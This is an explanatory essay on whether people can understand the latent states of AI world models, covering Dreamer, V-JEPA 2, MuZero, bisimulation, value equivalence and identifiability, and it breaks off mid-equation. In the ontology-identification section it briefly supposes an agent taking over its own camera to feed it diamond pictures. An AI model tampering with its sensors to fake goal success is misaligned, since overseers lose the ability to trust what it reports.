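# Can people understand the states an AI agent learns? Language, human feedback and readable world models

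## What a learned state space is and what it means to understand one

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an agent's surroundings change when the agent acts. A household robot can use one to plan. When its owner tells it to "clean the room", the robot predicts the result of one action, then of the next, and chooses actions that lead to a clean room. The plan exists only as a sequence of vectors, or lists of numbers. Each vector represents one future situation, but nobody chose what its numbers mean.

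Before the robot moves, the owner would want to know which possessions it will throw away, which it will store, and whether it will carry a glass of red wine across a new carpet. These examples come from Barker and Leonetti (2026), *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language*. A list of actions does not answer such questions. If the robot announces that it will "wipe the table", the owner still cannot tell whether it expects objects on the table, what it would do with them, or whether it has the right cloth. That information is in the states the robot expects to reach, which are the unexplained numbers.

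### States, observations and decision processes

A state is a summary of the situation that holds what one needs to predict the consequences of each action. For the cleaning robot it might include the position of every object, the contents of every cup and the charge left in the battery. The standard formalism is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts:

- S, the set of states, and A, the set of actions;
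- T, the transition function, where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a turns state s into state s′;
- R, the reward function, where R(s, a) is a number that scores taking action a in state s;
- γ, the discount factor, a number from 0 up to (but not including) 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy, π, and the goal of learning is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

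A robot can rarely observe the state directly. For example, its camera does not show what is in a closed drawer. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) accounts for this by adding a set of observations X and an emission function O, where O(s, x) is the probability of observing x when the true state is s. The full list is ⟨S, A, T, R, X, O, γ⟩.

Because one observation is not enough, the agent has to summarise its history. *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) describes a latent state as a learned function of everything the agent has observed and done so far. We can write this as ŝₜ = φ(x₁, a₁, x₂, a₂, …, xₜ), where the hat marks the agent's own version of the state. The world model predicts ŝₜ₊₁ from ŝₜ and aₜ. The latent state space is the set of all values ŝ can take.

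Ideally, an agent would work out the exact probability of every true state in S given its history. That list of probabilities would be enough to forecast observations and to choose the best action under any reward. It would also be readable, at least where S itself is, because each entry would belong to a known state. Learned latent states approximate the usefulness of this list, but their entries aren't labelled.

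### How Dreamer computes a latent state

Dreamer is a family of agents that learn behaviour inside a world model. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) presents the third generation, which handled more than 150 tasks with one configuration and learned to collect diamonds in the video game *Minecraft* without human examples. The agent's latent state has two parts, ŝₜ = (hₜ, zₜ). At each time step the model does the following.

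1. The recurrent part updates the memory: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁). This is an ordinary calculation with no chance in it, and hₜ carries information about things no longer in view.
2. The encoder combines the memory with the new observation and samples the stochastic part: zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ). The sample consists of discrete codes, not of freely varying numbers.
3. The dynamics predictor makes a guess at the same quantity from memory alone, without the observation: ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ). Together with the recurrent update it forms the predictor of the world model, the part that computes the next state from the current state and an action.
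4. A decoder reconstructs the observation from (hₜ, zₜ), and two further networks predict the reward and whether the episode continues.

Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses, L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 L_rep. The prediction loss, L_pred, penalises errors in the reconstructed observation, the reward and the continuation signal. The other two both measure how far the predictor's probabilities for zₜ are from the encoder's. L_dyn trains the predictor to match the encoder, while L_rep trains the encoder to produce states that are easier to predict. If the encoder went too far, its states would be trivial to predict because they would contain no information about the input. Hafner and colleagues prevent this by switching both losses off once the gap is below a fixed threshold. None of the three losses refers to human concepts such as cups or drawers.

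A rollout is a sequence of imagined states that starts from the current latent state. At each step, the policy picks an action, the recurrent part updates, and the dynamics predictor supplies ẑ in place of the encoder's z, because there is no future observation to encode. Hafner and colleagues train the policy on 16-step rollouts, together with a second network that estimates the reward to come after the rollout ends. When Dreamer acts in its environment, it takes each action straight from the policy and does not look ahead. So a Dreamer agent's "plan" is something an observer obtains by running the policy forward inside the model, as Barker and Leonetti do. It is a forecast of the agent's behaviour and its effects, and either part can be wrong.

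One way to inspect such a forecast is to turn it into images with the decoder. Given five images and a list of actions, Dreamer predicted the next 45 frames of a maze and of a four-legged robot. These images help, but a viewer cannot tell which details the state records and which the decoder fills in, and the images have no labels.

### Three training signals

Much of the content of Dreamer's states comes from reconstruction. The decoder has to rebuild the image, so the state tends to keep what the image shows, whether or not it matters for the task. Joint-embedding models do not reconstruct the image. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having a predictor fill in the latent representation of the hidden parts rather than their pixels. The encoder can therefore drop unpredictable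 detail, such as the position of each blade of grass. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, trains its states only to support choosing moves and predicting reward and value (the total reward the agent can expect from a state onwards), so the states can omit anything irrelevant to those tasks. Kim places the three approaches on a spectrum of compression, from states that are faithful to the observation to states that keep only what the task needs, and warns that a state good enough for predicting observations may still lack distinctions that matter for choosing actions.

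V-JEPA 2 also shows a second way to plan. After the video training, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and used under 62 hours of robot video to train a new predictor that also takes the robot's movements as input. The latent state of a single frame is an array of 16 × 16 × 1408 numbers, or about 360,000. To make a robot arm pick up an object, the operator supplies a picture of the goal. The system encodes the picture, tries many action sequences in rollouts, and looks for the one whose final state is closest to the goal state. It carries out the first action and then plans again. Here the robot does have a plan when it acts, in the form of a path through a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions.

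Speed is a large part of why robots plan in a latent space instead of in pictures, which a person could at least watch. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that planning takes about 16 seconds per action in V-JEPA 2's latent space, compared with about 4 minutes by generating pixels.

### The leading world models in late 2026

World models now produce such different outputs that no single ranking covers them. Science and Technology Daily (科技日报) reports in *世界模型* (2026) that Fei-Fei Li and the company World Labs published a classification of these models in June 2026. It divides them into renderers, which output pixels, simulators, which output geometry and physical states, and planners, which output actions.

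Google DeepMind's Genie 4, released in October 2026, is the leading model for generating worlds that users can explore. The company's *Genie 4* page describes it as its most realistic and interactive world model so far. Only selected testers have access, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*. The main open alternative is NVIDIA's Cosmos 3. Its interactive versions, which Joshi (2026) announced in *New NVIDIA Cosmos 3 Open Models for Interactive World Simulation*, generate the next stretch of video in response to each action of a driving or robot policy. NVIDIA leaves open whether the videos are good enough for training and testing policies, according to a Korean summary of the technical report, *NVIDIA, 행동과 제어 입력에 반응해 다음 장면을 생성하는 Cosmos 3 월드 시뮬레이션* (2026).

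The newest results in latent planning come from joint-embedding models. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) stacks several of these models, each with its own latent space, so that higher levels predict further ahead. This raised success on a simulated maze task from 18% to 73%. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trains the world model and the policy together and reports 89.7% on tasks that involve contact with objects, up from 28.6% for earlier joint-embedding planners. The owner's questions are hardest to answer for these systems because they have no decoder in the planning loop.

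### Four senses of "understanding"

A person can understand a state space in four different senses, and a method may deliver one of them without the rest.

The simplest kind of understanding is naming, which means being able to say what a state represents, for instance that the wine glass is full and the robot is in the hallway. Most of the owner's questions are about this.

Understanding can also mean predicting what the agent will do from a given state. Being able to name what a state represents doesn't guarantee this. A robot's owner may correctly read its state as "there is a glass on the carpet" and still not know whether the robot will pick the glass up or drive into it. Prediction doesn't require names either, since someone who has watched a robot for months may predict its moves without knowing how it represents the room.

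Understanding a state can also mean being able to change it with the expected effect. If certain numbers stand for "the glass is full", setting them to the values for "empty" should make the robot stop treating the glass as something that can spill. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes a well-known example from a language model that earlier researchers had trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the review was favourable. The model wrote negative text when the researchers fixed that neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one.

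Finally, a person may know what the state leaves out. Suppose the robot's states do not distinguish wet paint from dry. Then even an accurate translation of its plan will never mention wet paint, and the owner may assume there is none. This sense of understanding may matter most for safety, but it is easy to neglect because the other three all start from something the state contains.

### Probes and a definition of "world model"

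The usual tool for naming is the probe, a small model that predicts a concept from a latent state. Researchers freeze the world model, collect its latent states, label each one with the right answer (was the door open?), and fit a simple function, typically a linear one, to predict the labels from the states. If the probe does well on states it was not trained on, the states contain the information in a form that a simple function can read.

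Probes can also give evidence that a learned state leaves information out. Zhang and colleagues trained probes on every level of H-JEPA in the maze task, where the agent is a simulated four-legged "ant". The ant's position stayed easy to recover at all levels, but its body pose became harder to recover at higher levels. The joints swing back and forth much faster than the ant moves through the maze, so a model that predicts far ahead cannot keep track of them. In the object manipulation tasks, where fast and slow changes are closer in speed, the higher levels lost little information. A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a larger probe might have recovered the pose.

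Success has its own trap, because the probe may be picking up something that the network did not work out. Li and colleagues built their 2025 definition of a world model around this difficulty. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world W is a real living room, and a camera, the observation function α, turns it into input X. The first half of the network, f₁, turns X into internal activations Z; the second half, f₂, turns Z into motor commands Y. Let M be a simplified picture of the world, here the robot's place on a floor plan, and let m be the function that takes the real room to that floor plan. The network contains the world model M if there is a simple function g, in effect a probe, such that

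m = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α.

The equation means that reading the floor plan off the network's activations gives the same result as drawing it from the room itself. Both g and m must be simple, since otherwise any network would contain a model of anything. For m, "simple" can mean that a human labeller could apply it. In practice, the equation only has to hold approximately.

Further conditions rule out trivial cases and tie the model to behaviour:

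- The world model is *learned* if no equally simple function reads M directly from the input. Counts of which words occur together already contain a rough map of some facts about the world, so finding such facts inside a language model may show little about the model.
- It is *emergent* if no simple function reads M from the output. A network whose task is to report sentiment must represent sentiment, and finding it there is no discovery.
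- It is *causal* if M predicts some aspect of what the network does. The neuron in the review model qualifies, since it sets the tone of the text.
- It is *causally complete* if M determines the entire output. The same neuron fails this test, because it does not settle which character comes next.

The definition depends on what is inside the network, not on how well it performs. A program that looks up the right tic-tac-toe position in a table makes perfect predictions, but Li and colleagues do not consider it to have a model of the game.

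This use of "world model" differs from the engineering one. Dreamer is a world model in the engineering sense because its designers built a part that predicts the next state. To find out whether it also contains a world model of cups and drawers in Li and colleagues' sense, researchers have to test each concept separately. Their definition covers only the representation of states and leaves the effects of actions to later work. It therefore applies to naming a state and, through the causal condition, to changing one. But a probe that passes every test on the present state may still be wrong about a state ten steps into a rollout.

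### Five views on what to do

Some researchers expect learned states to contain human concepts even without training designed to put them there, so the task is to find them. Others would leave the agent's learning unconstrained and translate its states into words after training. A third group wants to use language or human feedback to shape the states during training, as Barker and Leonetti do when they train Dreamer jointly with a translator. A fourth would build the states from named concepts or program code. A fifth thinks people should learn the machine's concepts where human vocabulary has no match.

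## Why an agent's own states may not match human concepts

Training shapes an agent's latent states to serve an objective, such as rebuilding an image, predicting what comes next or earning reward. Human concepts developed for other purposes. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, suggests that people evolved their standard mental representations together with the desires attached to them. For example, people have a built-in way of representing other people and a built-in wish not to be embarrassed in front of them. A cleaning robot has no such history, but its states can still overlap with its owner's concepts because both have to deal with the same room. How much they overlap depends on the robot's objective.

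### A room with a key, a door and a vase

Suppose a robot moves around a room of 5 × 5 squares. A key lies on one square, and there is a locked door in the wall. The robot earns a reward of 1 for going through the door, which ends the episode, and 0 for everything else. The wallpaper has one of 16 designs, which differs from episode to episode. A vase stands on another square. It breaks if the robot drives over it, but neither the vase nor the shards slow the robot down.

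A full description of the situation gives the robot's square (25 options), its progress (no key, key in hand, or door open), the wallpaper (16 options) and the vase (intact or broken). That makes 25 × 3 × 16 × 2 = 2,400 states, a few of which cannot occur. The robot's owner would want to know about the vase but probably not about the wallpaper.

### What a state can be sufficient for

Kim uses the term *sufficiency constraint* for the demand that a particular use places on a state: the state has to keep what the use requires and may drop the rest. Kim sorts world models by six such uses, which look like this in the room:

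- A *predictive embedding* supports forecasts of later latent states, so it needs whatever makes the room's future predictable.
- A *belief state* also covers what the camera cannot see at the moment, such as a key lying behind the robot.
- *Object and causal structure* gives each thing its own component, so the key, the door and the vase would each have separate numbers.
- A *latent action interface* is for learning from videos that carry no record of the actions. It captures the changes an agent could bring about, such as picking up a key.
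- A *planning interface* arranges the states so that the distance between two of them reflects how hard it is to get from one to the other.
- A *memory substrate* preserves facts over long periods, for instance that the vase broke before the robot left the room.

Of these uses, only object structure and planning interfaces that take goals in words come close to requiring human concepts. Object structure does because people also divide rooms into objects. For the other uses, a state can be fully sufficient even if people can't interpret it.

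A state that predicts well can also fail when the robot does something new. Suppose the robot learns from videos in which people always step around the vase. It may predict such videos very well but have no basis for predicting what happens when a robot drives into the vase. Kim treats it as a standard result about causation that recordings alone cannot determine what other actions would have led to, unless the designers add assumptions or let the agent try those actions.

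### Why wallpaper gets into the state

A model that has to rebuild the camera image tends to keep the wallpaper because it fills so much of the picture. Say the image has 10,000 pixels, of which the wallpaper covers 6,000 and the key 20. Getting the wallpaper wrong can then add 300 times as much error as leaving out the key, so a state too small to hold everything will probably lose the key first. It will keep the vase if the vase covers enough pixels. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, describe the same problem in self-driving cars, where a reconstruction model has to represent cloud shapes and architectural details that have nothing to do with steering.

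A world model that doesn't reconstruct images can still store irrelevant background details. A background that barely changes between frames is very easy to predict, so a model can lower its prediction error by storing it. *JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) tested DINO-WM, a world model that predicts the outputs of a frozen image encoder instead of pixels. When the researchers changed the background of a simulated maze, DINO-WM no longer reached the goal, although the maze worked exactly as before.

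### Bisimulation: same rewards, same transitions

A state abstraction is a rule that treats several situations as one state. The strictest common rule is bisimulation. It sorts states into groups such that any two states s₁ and s₂ in the same group satisfy two conditions for every action a:

R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a), and

P(G | s₁, a) = P(G | s₂, a) for every group G.

Here P(G | s, a) is the probability of landing in group G, which is the sum of T(s, a, s′) over all s′ in G. Two merged states therefore earn the same reward now and lead to the same groups with the same probabilities, so no sequence of actions can make their rewards differ.

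We can find the coarsest grouping for the room by starting with all 2,400 states in one group and splitting it only where a condition fails.

1. Moving forward earns 1 if the robot stands at the open door and 0 otherwise, so the states with the robot at the open door form a new group.
2. If the robot stands at the locked door with the key, the action "unlock" leads to that new group. Without the key it does not. Holding the key thus becomes a distinction, even though the key itself earns nothing.
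3. The splits spread backwards to states one move earlier, then two moves earlier, until every group satisfies both conditions.

At most 25 × 3 = 75 groups are left. The wallpaper and the vase affect neither the rewards nor where the robot's actions take it, so they never cause a split, and "vase intact" and "vase broken" become the same state.

The result also depends on what the agent has experienced. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) discusses tasks where the reward is zero or constant most of the time. Until the robot first gets through the door, it has only seen rewards of 0. Based on those rewards, all 2,400 states belong in one group, and neither the key nor the vase appears relevant.

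Exact merging is impractical in continuous spaces, since the tiniest difference in reward or movement keeps two states apart. Researchers therefore use a distance in place of a yes-or-no rule:

d(s₁, s₂) = max over a of [(1 − c) · |R(s₁, a) − R(s₂, a)| + c · W(s₁, s₂, a)].

W measures how far apart the two distributions over next states are. It is the least "work" needed to turn one into the other, where d measures how far probability has to move. The constant c, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. If two states differ only in the vase, d is 0. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues trained an encoder so that distances between its latent states matched a version of d for the agent's current policy. In a highway driving simulator, the encoder learned to ignore clouds, weather and time of day.

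Toso and colleagues added a similar encoder to DINO-WM. The new model still worked when backgrounds changed, and its latent states were up to ten times smaller. They left out the reward term because the model is meant for tasks that nobody has specified yet. Leaving it out does not guarantee that the model keeps the vase, because without rewards, putting every state in a single group satisfies the remaining condition. To prevent this, they had to add a term that forces the latent states to vary, and what information the states keep depends partly on that term. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) presents another method without rewards, which keeps what the agent can control. This would seem to favour the vase, which the robot can break, over the wallpaper, which it cannot change.

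### Value equivalence and shortest codes

Bisimulation still requires the model to predict the next group correctly. Value equivalence, which Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) introduced in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, is about getting values right. It builds on the Bellman operator, the one-step update that planners apply repeatedly to work out how good each state is:

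(B_π v)(s) = the expected value of R(s, a) + γ v(s′),

where policy π picks the action a, s′ is the state that follows, and v is any function that gives each state a number. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if this update gives the same result in both models for every policy and function in the sets.

In *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), the same researchers loosened the requirement, so that a model only has to give the right final value for each policy. If the state has two parts, x and y, and the values depend only on x, the model can assign any behaviour to y. Grimm and colleagues give the background of an image as an example of y.

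The model may therefore merge "intact" and "broken" for the vase, as bisimulation does, or it may keep a vase variable but predict it wrongly, so that broken vases mend themselves in its rollouts. The second outcome is arguably worse for the owner, because a probe could find the variable and make it look trustworthy.

The fewer policies a model has to evaluate correctly, the less it needs to contain. For example, one policy might be to go straight to the key and then to the door. If n moves remain, including the one through the door, the value is γⁿ⁻¹. A model whose entire state is the number n gets every value right for this policy, even though it doesn't represent the key, the door or the squares. Its state could be n = 7 both when the robot is holding the key on the far side of the room and when it is near the door but hasn't picked up the key yet.

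Hutter (2009), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a different criterion that needs neither a given set of states nor known transition probabilities. It looks for the map φ from histories to states that minimises

Cost(φ) = L(states | actions) + L(rewards | states, actions) + L(φ),

where L is the length of a code in bits. If there are too few states, the rewards look random and take many bits to encode. If there are too many, states rarely repeat and most of the bits go on describing them.

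In Hutter's test case, each observation is a coin flip, 0 or 1, and the reward is twice the previous flip plus the current one. After 1,000 steps, the formulas give a total code length of about 2,015 bits for a state that remembers nothing, 2,036 for one that remembers the last flip, 1,096 for the last two flips and 1,279 for the last three. The code is shortest with two flips, which are exactly what the reward depends on. In the room, including the vase in the state adds information to encode without shortening the code for the rewards, so the map with the shortest total code leaves the vase out. *Feature Reinforcement Learning In Practice* (2011) favors reward-relevant states even more strongly by giving extra weight to the code for rewards.

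Hutter recognized that which details matter depends on the task. Small details of an image are irrelevant to someone driving a car, but they may help someone buying a painting tell an original from a copy. A map that kept every detail that might matter one day would discard almost nothing, so it would be useless as a summary.

### What studies of MuZero found

Grimm and colleagues showed that, under mild assumptions, training MuZero comes close to training for proper value equivalence. This makes MuZero a natural place to look for the effects described above. Most of the studies date from 2020 to 2024 and used small networks on games, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

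*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reports an experiment in which MuZero also had to reconstruct its observations. Its model became more faithful to the game, but MuZero played about as well as before, so it evidently had not needed the detail its model had left out.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how well MuZero's learned model predicts rewards. The researchers trained 30 agents on each of two control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. Predictions one or two steps ahead were nearly perfect, but errors grew as the model predicted further ahead, even for actions the agent normally took, and were larger still for action sequences it rarely chose. When the researchers removed the learned policy that guides MuZero's search and let it explore the model freely,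 planning failed completely in the landing task and in Breakout. MuZero seems to succeed partly because its search stays where the model is accurate. An owner who asks what would happen if a robot did something unusual could therefore get an inaccurate answer.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) turned MuZero's learned states back into pictures. They trained a decoder together with MuZero on two board games, Go and Gomoku, and three Atari games. In familiar positions, the decoder placed the stones correctly in the board games, but in Atari it blurred the ghosts in Ms. Pacman and failed to show the ball in Breakout. It did worse on unfamiliar positions and on states many steps into a rollout. In the Atari games, the pictures diverged from the real game once rollouts exceeded the five steps used in training.

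A bad picture, like a failed probe, is only weak evidence that something is missing from the agent's state. The Breakout agent scored 359 points with the decoder and 383 without it, which would be hard to do without tracking the ball, so the decoder may have failed to draw it. Training with a decoder also pushes the states towards being decodable, so an ordinary MuZero's states may be harder to read than the good pictures suggest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes MuZero's latent state as useful for planning even if nobody can interpret it as a physical state.

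### Finding "diamond" in a model that has no such unit

If a model represents "vase intact" and "vase broken" as the same state, no translator can recover the difference from that state, and no penalty computed from it can protect the vase. In other cases the state contains the information, but nobody knows where or in what form. Arbital calls this the ontology identification problem, where an ontology is the set of things a model treats as existing.

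Suppose designers want an agent to make as much diamond as possible, with diamond defined as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The goal has to refer to something inside the agent's model. But if the model is whichever program best predicts the signals from the agent's camera, only those predicted signals have a known meaning. The program might represent atoms in any format, and no general rule exists for reading the amount of diamond from an arbitrary program. Asking for pictures of diamonds does not help, because the agent could take over its camera and feed it pictures.

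The designers may also be wrong about what diamonds are, and the agent's concepts could then become better than theirs. Arbital gives the example of designers who know about atoms but not nuclei. They make "carbon atom" a basic unit of the model and define the goal in terms of it. Then the agent sees experiments that reveal protons and neutrons. If it can only consider worlds made of indivisible atoms, its simplest explanation is that a gigantic computer made of such atoms is simulating nuclear physics. It would then try to make diamonds in the imaginary world that contains the computer.

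An agent that could adopt nuclear physics would avoid this mistake, but its new model would have no basic unit for carbon. The obvious replacement, "a nucleus with six protons", would also include carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier by two neutrons. The designers' concept does not settle whether carbon-14 counts, because they did not know there was a choice to make. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. We could know every fact about chimpanzee brains and still have to decide what we value about people.

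An agent can change how it represents the world without discovering new physics. According to Arbital, an agent would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered what they are made of. A probe fitted to the old representation could then stop working. Even if people correctly matched the agent's states to human concepts, they would still need a way to make it report what it knows, a problem called eliciting latent knowledge.

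One critic, commenting on Arbital's article, argues that the problem is an artifact of the diamond example, which tempts people to write the goal directly into a fixed model of the world, an approach everyone agrees does not work. The critic argues that an agent that learned from experience what a word refers to could use the same method again after its model of physics changed. The critic accepts that it is hard to make agents care about things in the real world, but thinks this is a strange way to describe the difficulty. The argument is persuasive for words the agent has learned well, but it helps less with carbon-14, where past usage does not determine the answer.

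### Shared surroundings and shared tasks

There are also reasons to expect a smaller mismatch. A household robot and its owner deal with the same doors, stairs and solid objects, and a model that left these out would predict badly. Arbital mentions the hope that the simplest accurate model of the world, written in a rich enough language for describing causes, would contain "diamond" as a category of its own. Some researchers go further and expect capable models to converge on similar representations.

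Value equivalence is a formal version of this argument. Grimm and colleagues proved that adding policies and functions can only shrink the set of acceptable models, and that with enough of them only the true model remains. One extra task can be enough to require a model to distinguish an intact vase from a broken one. If the task rewards the robot for delivering the vase intact, a model that merges the two states will get the values wrong.

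Determining everything takes far more. For the room, even if the rewards are known, their result requires as many independent policies as there are actions and 2,400 independent functions, one for each state. This would determine only which distinctions the model makes. A network with continuous latent states could still mix and stretch the numbers that encode those distinctions.

*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) also provides some experimental support. Its algorithm takes a list of concepts with human names and chooses the ones an agent needs. A concept is relevant if dropping it would make the agent confuse states that call for different actions. The algorithm judges this by comparing Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. If merged states never differ by more than ε in Q, the agent loses at most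 2ε/(1 − γ)² in value, where γ is the discount factor. This bound is loose, since at γ = 0.99 it is 20,000 times ε. In experiments, though, the algorithm recovered the sets of concepts that people had picked by hand and performed as well or better with them.

So people can make the same distinctions that a task requires, at least when they choose their concepts with the task in mind. However, the test could not have found a concept that people lack, because every candidate already had a human name. For the vase, ε is 0, so the algorithm could drop it from the list without making the robot perform worse. Shared tasks make it likely that the robot and its owner will agree on the key and the door, which both need, but do little to make them agree on things that only the owner cares about.

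## Why continuous states are harder to read

Even if a robot's state contains everything its owner cares about, the owner still has to find it. When a model has a few dozen separate states, a person can list them, watch what happens in each and label it. This does not work when the states are vectors of real numbers, because the robot may never be in exactly the same state twice.

### Turning a network into a list of states

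Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, tried to turn continuous states into a finite list. They started with networks that played Atari games and kept a memory of 32 real numbers. For each one, they trained a second network to convert the memory into a code whose units could only be −1, 0 or 1, and then to reconstruct the memory from that code. They inserted the second network into the original so that the whole memory had to pass through the code, and did the same for the features of the screen image. They then recorded which codes occurred during play and which followed which. The result is a finite-state machine, with a list of states, an action for each, and a table of transitions.

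A code with 64 such units has 3⁶⁴ possible values, or about 10³⁰, but a game of Pong used only about 380 of them. A standard algorithm then merged all states whose differences had no effect on the machine's behaviour. The ranges below cover four code sizes.

| Game | States before merging | States after merging | Score of original network | Score of machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 373–383 | 3–4 | 21 | 21 |
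| Bowling | 26–49 | 24–33 | 60 | 60 |
| Boxing | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 100 | 97–100 |
| Breakout | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 773 | 377–423 |
| Space Invaders | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 |

The machines revealed behavior that was hard to see by watching the games. The Pong player did not use its memory, and the Bowling player ignored the screen and repeated a fixed sequence of actions. The lower scores in Breakout and Space Invaders came from rare situations that the codes represented badly. For example, after clearing the first board in Breakout, the machine failed to press the button that continues the game. Koul and colleagues left the meaning of the individual states to later work.

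Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found the small machines hard to interpret because a single state often covered screens that look completely different to a person. As with bisimulation in the room with the vase, this happens because merging preserves behaviour but ignores meaning. The team therefore went back to the unmerged machines, which had up to about 2,500 states, and simplified only the diagrams, for instance by drawing a long unbranched chain of states as one arrow. In all seven Atari games, they could then delete every branch but one wherever the machine's next state depended on the screen without changing the score, so the players' apparent decisions in response to the screen had made no difference to the result.

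These were small policy networks, not world models, in games without randomness. Still, they are the best case for readability. Even with a complete list of states, someone has to work out what each one stands for and whether it matters.

### Different numbers, same predictions

With continuous states there is a more basic problem. Write z for the latent state, g for the predictor and d for the decoder, so that g(z, a) is the next state after action a and d(z) is the predicted image. Let T be any invertible function, that is, any way of changing the numbers that one can undo. Now build a second model that stores z* = T(z) instead of z and uses

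g*(z*, a) = T(g(T⁻¹(z*), a)) and d*(z*) = d(T⁻¹(z*)).

The new predictor undoes T, makes the old prediction and applies T again. If the second model starts a rollout at T(z), its next state is therefore T(g(z, a)), and each later state is also T applied to the first model's state. The new decoder undoes T first, so both models predict the same images at every step. A network that predicts rewards can be adjusted in the same way. Comparing predictions with data therefore cannot distinguish the two models.

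Take a cart on a track, with position x and velocity v. In each time step the cart moves by v, and the action a changes its velocity:

x′ = x + v and v′ = v + a.

A learned model might instead store p = x + v and q = x − v. Since x = (p + q)/2 and v = (p − q)/2, its predictor has to be

p′ = 1.5p − 0.5q + a and q′ = 0.5p + 0.5q − a.

Suppose the cart is at x = 2 with v = 1 and the action is a = 1. The ordinary model predicts x′ = 3 and v′ = 2. The other model starts from p = 3 and q = 1 and predicts p′ = 5 and q′ = 1, which again means a position of 3 and a velocity of 2.

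Neither p nor q corresponds to anything a person would name. If someone mistakes p for the cart's position and raises it by 1, the cart moves by half a unit and also speeds up by half a unit. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives a household example in which a robot has to slide a cup to the left without moving the knife beside it. If one latent number mixes the positions of both, a correction meant for the cup can also shift the knife.

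A linear probe can still read the cart's position, which is half the sum of p and q, but it fails when T is not linear. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) includes the example of a spiral, which turns each point (x, v) around the origin by an angle of π times its distance from the origin. One can undo this exactly, because turning a point doesn't change its distance. But if x and v are independent and follow standard bell curves, the best linear probe on the spiral coordinates explains only about 1% of the variation in the cart's position. A large nonlinear probe could unwind the spiral, but it would not count under Li and colleagues' definition, which requires a simple probe.

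The same argument applies to a model with n discrete states, but the ambiguity is much less harmful there. An invertible map from a list of n states to itself can only shuffle the list, so a person can remove the ambiguity by looking at each state once and labelling it. For the 75 groups of states in the room with the key, that takes 75 labels. On a continuous space, no finite number of labels can pin down an arbitrary T, because T could still vary between the labelled points.

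### What makes a representation unique

Researchers call a representation identifiable if the data and the training objective determine it, apart from harmless changes such as reordering. Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that identifiability is impossible in general without extra assumptions. Suppose the world has two or more independent continuous factors, such as the position of a cup and the brightness of a lamp. Infinitely many invertible maps mix every factor into every new coordinate without changing the overall probability distribution. A model built on the mixed coordinates produces the same data as one built on the real factors, so no method can distinguish the two using only the data.

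One can construct such a map by rescaling each factor to follow a bell curve, rotating the resulting cloud of points, and then reversing the rescaling. The rotation mixes the factors but leaves the cloud's shape unchanged because the cloud is round.

Something besides the observations has to break the tie. Several kinds of information can do so:

- *Labels.* If T is known to be linear, two labelled states are enough for the cart, provided they are not multiples of each other. The map has four unknown coefficients, and each labelled state supplies two equations.
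- *Auxiliary variables.* These are facts recorded with each observation, such as the time of day, that change how the factors vary. Lamps vary more at night, while cups do not.
- *Interventions.* An action that moves the cup and leaves the lamp alone helps to separate them. *IADD-TR* (2026) contains a proof that treating actions as interventions can identify each hidden component, as long as their effects vary enough between situations.
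- *Sparsity.* One can assume that each factor directly influences only a few others. A proof in *World Action Verifier* (2026) uses an earlier result of this kind, which recovers the factors up to their order and a separate invertible rescaling of each. The cart's position might then appear as x³, but it would not be mixed with the velocity.

### Joint-embedding models and free rotations

Joint-embedding models have no decoder to tie their states to images. According to *Social-JEPA* (2026), if such a model predicts perfectly, applying any invertible linear map to its states and adjusting the predictor to match keeps the loss at zero. When predictions are imperfect, stretching the latent space changes the loss somewhat, because the loss depends on distances in that space.

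LeJEPA, the training recipe behind the LeWorldModel family, narrows the choice. It pulls the latent states of related observations together, for instance two neighbouring frames of a video, and pushes the states as a whole towards an isotropic Gaussian. This is a round cloud in which every coordinate follows the same bell curve and none is correlated with another. Klindt and colleagues proved what this achieves in a world whose true factors also form such a cloud and change according to

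z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

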